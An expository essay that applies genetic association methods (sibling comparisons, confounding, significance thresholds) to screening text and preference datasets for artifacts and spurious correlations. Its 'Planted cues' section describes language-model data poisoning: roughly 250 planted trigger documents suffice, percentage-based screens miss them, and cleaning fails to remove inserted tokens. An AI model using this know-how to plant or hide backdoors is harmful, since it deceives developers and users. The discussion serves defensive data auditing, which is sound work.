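A parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one at random. Full siblings therefore differ in their variants by chance, though they have the same ancestry and usually the same home. A within-family study tests whether these differences go with differences in the trait, so ancestry cannot explain an association it finds. For example, if one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, their average is 1.5, and the study compares the deviations of +0.5 and −0.5 with the siblings' differences in the trait.

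*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* compared this method with an ordinary scan of the same people, about 178,000 siblings in 19 studies. Within families, the associations were 47% weaker for education, 22% weaker for cognitive ability and 10% weaker for height. Most of the 25 traits, including blood pressure, showed little evidence of a change. The ordinary estimates probably included effects of ancestry, of people choosing partners similar to themselves, and of parents' genes on the homes they provided. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* also found substantial bias in ordinary scans for some traits. Its estimates of the effects of people's own variants correlated with those of ordinary scans at only 0.49 for cognitive ability and 0.74 for education.

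The randomisation is not quite perfect. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2024) showed that another variant can bias a family-based estimate in proportion to 1 − 2c, where c is the chance that inheritance separates the two variants. For variants on different chromosomes, c is 1/2, so the bias is zero. Variants elsewhere on the same chromosome can cause some bias, often small for a single variant, but it can build up in a polygenic score. Siblings' genes can also affect each other's environment. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (Fletcher, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that sibling comparisons generally failed to recover the direct effects of polygenic scores when relatives' genes also influenced the trait.

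The nearest equivalent in a dataset is two responses to the same prompt. Preference datasets contain many such pairs, each labeled with the response that a person or a reward model preferred. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) screened seven of these datasets for features that predicted which response was preferred. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, trained an autoencoder with 32 latents on the differences, and tested each latent while adjusting for length. On LMArena, a website where users choose between chatbots' responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points.

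Comparing responses to the same prompt rules out the prompt's topic and difficulty as explanations. But a pair gives no information about a feature that both responses contain, just as two siblings give none about a variant they both carry. If both responses to every mathematics problem ended with "I hope it is correct", a within-pair screen would miss the phrase.

The more serious difference is that nothing shuffles the features of a response. When one model writes both responses, it samples its words at random, but each early word influences the later ones, so features tend to occur together. A longer answer may have more headings, more examples and more facts, and readers who want the facts will seem to like headings. Even two features that appear unrelated need not behave like variants on different chromosomes, which are inherited independently.

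When different models write the two responses in a pair, the responses share a prompt but are less like siblings than like unrelated people. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT with one from Mistral-7B-Instruct for each of 60,000 prompts, and used a reward model to choose between them. Roughly 70% of the preferred responses came from Gemma. Suppose Gemma always used emojis, Mistral never did, and emojis had no effect on the reward model's choices. The response with emojis would still be preferred roughly 70% of the time. In only 1,000 pairs, this would give a z of (700 − 500)/√250, or 12.6.

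The same problem could affect some of Movva and colleagues' findings. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains responses from 21 models. Responses in which the model declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic had a win rate 14 points lower, but the analysis adjusted only for length. If weaker models declined more often, part of the difference may be due to other faults in those models' responses.

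Huang and Goyal also made a version of their dataset that always labelled Gemma's response as the better one. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on each version and had another model compare its answers with GPT-4's. Llama's answers won 10.4% of these comparisons before training, 11.5% after training on the reward model's choices, and 9.0% after training on the fixed labels. After an adjustment for length, both trained models did better than the untrained one. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training on the fixed labels, five were emoji and most of the others were formatting symbols. Such symbols were also more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly found that training worked worse when the preferred response always came from another model than when the model being trained had written both responses.

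The model that wrote a response can also influence its label. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on responses from eight chatbots and found that they slightly favoured responses from their own base model. A reward model built on Gemma might therefore favour Gemma's style even when neither response was better.

A preference dataset should therefore record which model wrote each response. An analyst can then add a term for each model to the regression, or use only pairs in which the same model wrote both responses. If one model always uses emojis and another never does, only same-model pairs can help, and only those from models that use emojis some of the time. Dataset builders, unlike human geneticists, can also assign the feature themselves. A program could remove the emojis from one randomly chosen response in each pair before annotators see it. Any consistent preference for the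 edited or unedited responses would then be due to the edit.

### Text written to fit a label

Disease does not change the variants a patient inherited, so a geneticist knows which came first. In a dataset, either the text or the label can come first. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts language tasks by this order. For summaries and grammatical tags, the text comes first and an annotator responds to it. For reviews, the writer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. For question answering, the order depends on the dataset. SQuAD's builders chose informative passages and asked annotators to write questions about them, whereas Natural Questions started from search queries. Developers often combine such datasets regardless of the order.

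In SNLI, for example, the labels came before the text. A worker wrote "nobody" because the instructions asked for a contradiction. The three hypotheses for each premise share a premise and a writer, like siblings, but chance did not distribute words among them as it does genes. Comparing hypotheses within each set of three would rule out differences between workers as the explanation and would still detect the artifact.

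The order affects how to read p(y | x), the probability of a label given a feature. In a population sample, the probability of a disease given a variant is the carriers' risk. In MultiNLI, 76% of hypotheses with one of the four negation words are contradictions, but this is not a risk that negation carries. It combines two habits of the writers with a decision by the dataset's designers. Writers used a negation word in 16.3% of contradictions and 2.6% of other hypotheses, and the designers asked for contradictions a third of the time. If they had asked for contradictions only a tenth of the time, the same writers with the same habits would have produced

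p(contradiction | negation) = (0.1 × 0.163) / (0.1 × 0.163 + 0.9 × 0.026),

or about 41%. The odds ratio would still be 7.4. Geneticists rely on the same property of the odds ratio when they recruit as many patients as healthy people, even though most people do not have the disease.

When writers were given the label first, it is therefore clearer to report p(x | y), how often they used a feature for each label. This also makes Gardner and colleagues' standard more concrete. When labels are equally common, p(y | x) is uniform across labels only if writers use the feature equally often for every label. Writers could hardly do this with "not" and still write natural contradictions.

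The order also determines whether a feature-feature screen should compare texts only within each label. For example, a screen might look for links between slang and capital letters in two datasets of comments labelled toxic or harmless. In the first dataset, the label came before the text. Half of the writers had to produce toxic comments and half harmless ones. Within each label, they used slang and capitals independently, each in 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones. In the second dataset, the text came before the label. Slang and capitals occurred independently, each in half of the comments, and annotators marked a comment as toxic if it contained either.

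| What came first | Odds ratio in all comments | Odds ratio in toxic comments | Odds ratio in harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Text | 1 | 0 | Undefined |

In the label-first dataset, the label acts like a source, and comparing comments within each label removes the association it created. The same adjustment creates an association in the text-first dataset, because annotators marked a comment as toxic only if it had slang or capitals. Every toxic comment without slang therefore has capitals. Geneticists see this pattern when they study only patients. Two variants that each raise the risk of a disease can be unrelated in the population but negatively associated among people who have the disease.

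Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derived similar rules for testing models. The rules apply to a model whose predictions stay the same when an irrelevant property of the text changes, such as a film's genre. If the label influenced the text, its predictions must be independent of the property among examples with the same label. If the text influenced the label, and the property and label are associated because of a common cause, its predictions must be independent of the property across all examples.

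Using the wrong rule can penalise a good model. Suppose 60% of romantic comedy reviews are positive, compared with 40% of horror reviews. A perfect classifier would match those rates, so its predictions would depend on genre overall, but not among reviews with the same label. To make the two rates equal, a developer would have to make the classifier mislabel at least 10% of the reviews on average.

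The order does not always determine which rule to use. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and if horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, this selection links genre to sentiment. Veitch and colleagues showed that when such selection is the only source of the association in text-first data, the comparison should again be within labels. They also noted that a model can pass the right test and still respond to the property. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that passing implies nothing about how close the model is to ignoring the property. Editing the text remains the more direct test of whether the model responds to it.

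Nobody can tell from a table of counts whether the text or the label came first, so the people who collect the data need to record the order.

### Chance associations that a model can learn

A geneticist who mistakes a chance association in one study's patients for a real one is wrong about the population, but the association has no effect on how anyone's body works. A model trained on a fixed dataset, however, learns from the examples in it, including any associations that arose by chance.

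The word "opposing" occurred five times in Poliak and colleagues' SNLI counts, always in an entailment. If this was chance, reporting it as a habit of crowdworkers would be a false discovery, and the pattern would probably fail to replicate in new data. Every training example with the word would still be an entailment. The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures limit errors about the process that produced the data, but a model can still learn a chance pattern from the sample it is trained on.

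Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*) tested how few training examples can teach a model a spurious correlation. They added a pattern to a few training images of one class, in three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and measured the share for which the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, one to three training examples were enough to raise this share significantly in all three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

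A screen needs more examples than this. In the test that Gardner and colleagues ran on SNLI, a word that occurs with only one label has a z of about 1.41√n after n occurrences, so it needs about 13 occurrences to reach the threshold of 5. A strict screen can therefore miss an association that a network has enough examples to learn.

These experiments with images do not show that a language model would learn anything from five uses of "opposing". The noise was conspicuous and occurred nowhere else, whereas the sentences with "opposing" contain other words that help explain their labels. Small patterns in one corner of an image generally had weaker effects than the noise.

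In text, a cue can be as short as a single token. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single date into training texts with one label, then adapted language models to the task with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they put a date into all 25,000 test texts, one model assigned 24,686 of them to the associated class, while the base model assigned 14,003 to it. The adapted model had seen the cue in every training text with that label, and even the weakest version of the experiment put it in a quarter of those texts. The result shows that one token can dominate a prediction, but it doesn't show that this can happen when the token is rare in training.

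How to treat a finding that fails to replicate therefore depends on how it will be used. Someone improving the instructions for annotators can drop it, but someone about to train a model on the original sample should still plan to test whether the model relies on the feature if it almost determines the label in that sample. Training a second model on a new sample would also help, because chance associations will mostly differ between the two samples while artifacts of the collection process persist.

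Movva and colleagues pointed out that a model can learn a feature from preference data even if that feature didn't cause people's choices. A model can also learn a feature that matched their choices by chance.

### Planted cues

People who want to influence a model can write text that others will collect into a dataset. They may want the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and they can choose how often and where to plant that phrase.

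*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested attacks meant to make a language model useless when a trigger appeared. Success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while attacks with 100 did not succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on far more text.

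Many screens set their minimum frequency as a percentage. Jiang and colleagues required features to appear in at least 1% of documents in one comparison, and the sibling study kept only variants whose rarer version made up more than 1% of copies. In a collection of 250 million documents, a 1% minimum excludes every feature found in fewer than 2.5 million. Even a minimum of one in 100,000 would exclude a cue found in 250 documents.

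A frequency threshold is more reasonable in genetics because a rare variant affects few people. It may matter greatly to its carriers, but it can explain little of the variation in the population. Rarity in the training data doesn't limit the effect of a planted cue in this way, because a cue that occurs in one training document in a million may occur in every message that an attacker sends to the finished model.

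Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem by itself. In 250 million documents, two features that occur in the same two documents and nowhere else have a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1.9 billion pairs. A cue planted in 250 documents would easily pass, but so would two unusual phrases in the footer of a website with 250 pages. The planted cue would be one entry in an enormous list of harmless repetitions. It might even be missing from the list, because an autoencoder trained on other texts may have no latent for an invented phrase.

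Replication on a random split would not distinguish the cue from the footer, because both would replicate. Testing on a held-out source could expose a cue that came from one website, but an attacker could use several websites.

Cleaning the text is not a dependable defence. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that grammar checkers and paraphrasing did not reliably remove the tokens they had inserted, and sometimes treated them as part of the meaning. The team had more success measuring the trained model's attention. A model that relied on the inserted token spread its attention less widely over the text, and a spread consistently below 95% of the normal level suggested a problem. This method requires training the model first, and the experiments tested it on common cues.

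A search for planted cues should therefore set its minimum as a number of documents, well below the smallest number known to make an attack work, and should include exact strings as well as recognisable concepts. Records of who supplied each document can then help distinguish a footer from an attack. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the data, since an attacker who knows the minimum can stay below it.

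### The costs of false alarms and misses

In genetics, a false positive can occupy laboratories for years, as the candidate genes for depression did. A missed variant usually matters less, because a larger study can still find it. A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ therefore makes sense. The sibling study also used a more lenient threshold of 10⁻⁵ to choose variants for its combined scores, where one false inclusion among many does little harm.

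In an artifact screen, unlike a genome scan, a miss is often worse than a false alarm. Checking a false alarm may take someone a few minutes of reading. A missed artifact can become a shortcut in a widely used model, and the usual evaluation may not reveal it, because the shortcut also works on test examples that contain the same artifact.

Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. A finding with probability q of being false is worth reporting if the expected cost of reporting it is lower than that of leaving it out, qF < (1 − q)M, or

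q < M / (F + M).

A finding with a 79% chance of being false is still worth reading about if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, q must be below 10%.

This rule applies to each finding, not to the average over the list. If findings at the edge of the list were twice as likely to be false as the average, as in Efron's prostate cancer example, a 5% target would mean accepting findings with up to a 10% chance of being false. That cut-off is right only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, which seems a strange assumption for a list that people will check by hand. A target of 20% to 40% would often be more sensible. For the ten p-values used earlier to compare procedures, raising the Benjamini-Hochberg target from 5% to 30% would increase the number of reported features from five to eight.

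A list of 10,000 findings is not much use at any error rate, because it takes too long to read. On a very large dataset, requiring a minimum effect size is a better way to shorten the list than setting a stricter error rate.

A low target, such as 5%, makes more sense if a program will delete examples without a person checking the findings, because each false alarm can then remove useful data.

Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's voters disliked refusals and often preferred toxic responses to them, so they relabelled the harmful examples. Training on the corrected data improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2 without reducing overall performance. They had checked what the feature meant before they changed anything, so a false alarm would have wasted little more than the time spent checking.

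### What carries over

Genetics' methods of analysis transfer best because they do not depend on inheritance. The sibling study is a good model. Its 19 research groups ran the same automated scripts under a preregistered plan, which left little room to choose an analysis after seeing the results. The analysts selected variants using data from about 423,000 other people, so the winner's curse could not inflate the estimates they later compared. They also calculated standard errors by family, since siblings are not independent. A text screen can use all of these methods with documents, prompts and annotators.

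The study's main measure transfers too. It calculated how much an association shrank within families,

δ = 1 − (within-family estimate) / (population estimate).

For a dataset, the two estimates could be log odds ratios within sources and across the whole collection. A feature with a log odds ratio of 0.8 overall and 0.2 within sources would have a δ of 75%, so most of its association would come from differences between sources. A δ near zero would suggest that the association comes from something the sources share, such as the task itself or a habit of all the annotators.

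Most of the 25 traits showed little shrinkage, and comparing siblings reduces statistical power because they share so many variants. The study therefore recommended using large samples of unrelated people to discover variants, and family data to check results for traits that are sensitive to ancestry or upbringing. The same approach suits text, with a pooled screen to find candidates and comparisons within sources or pairs to interpret them.
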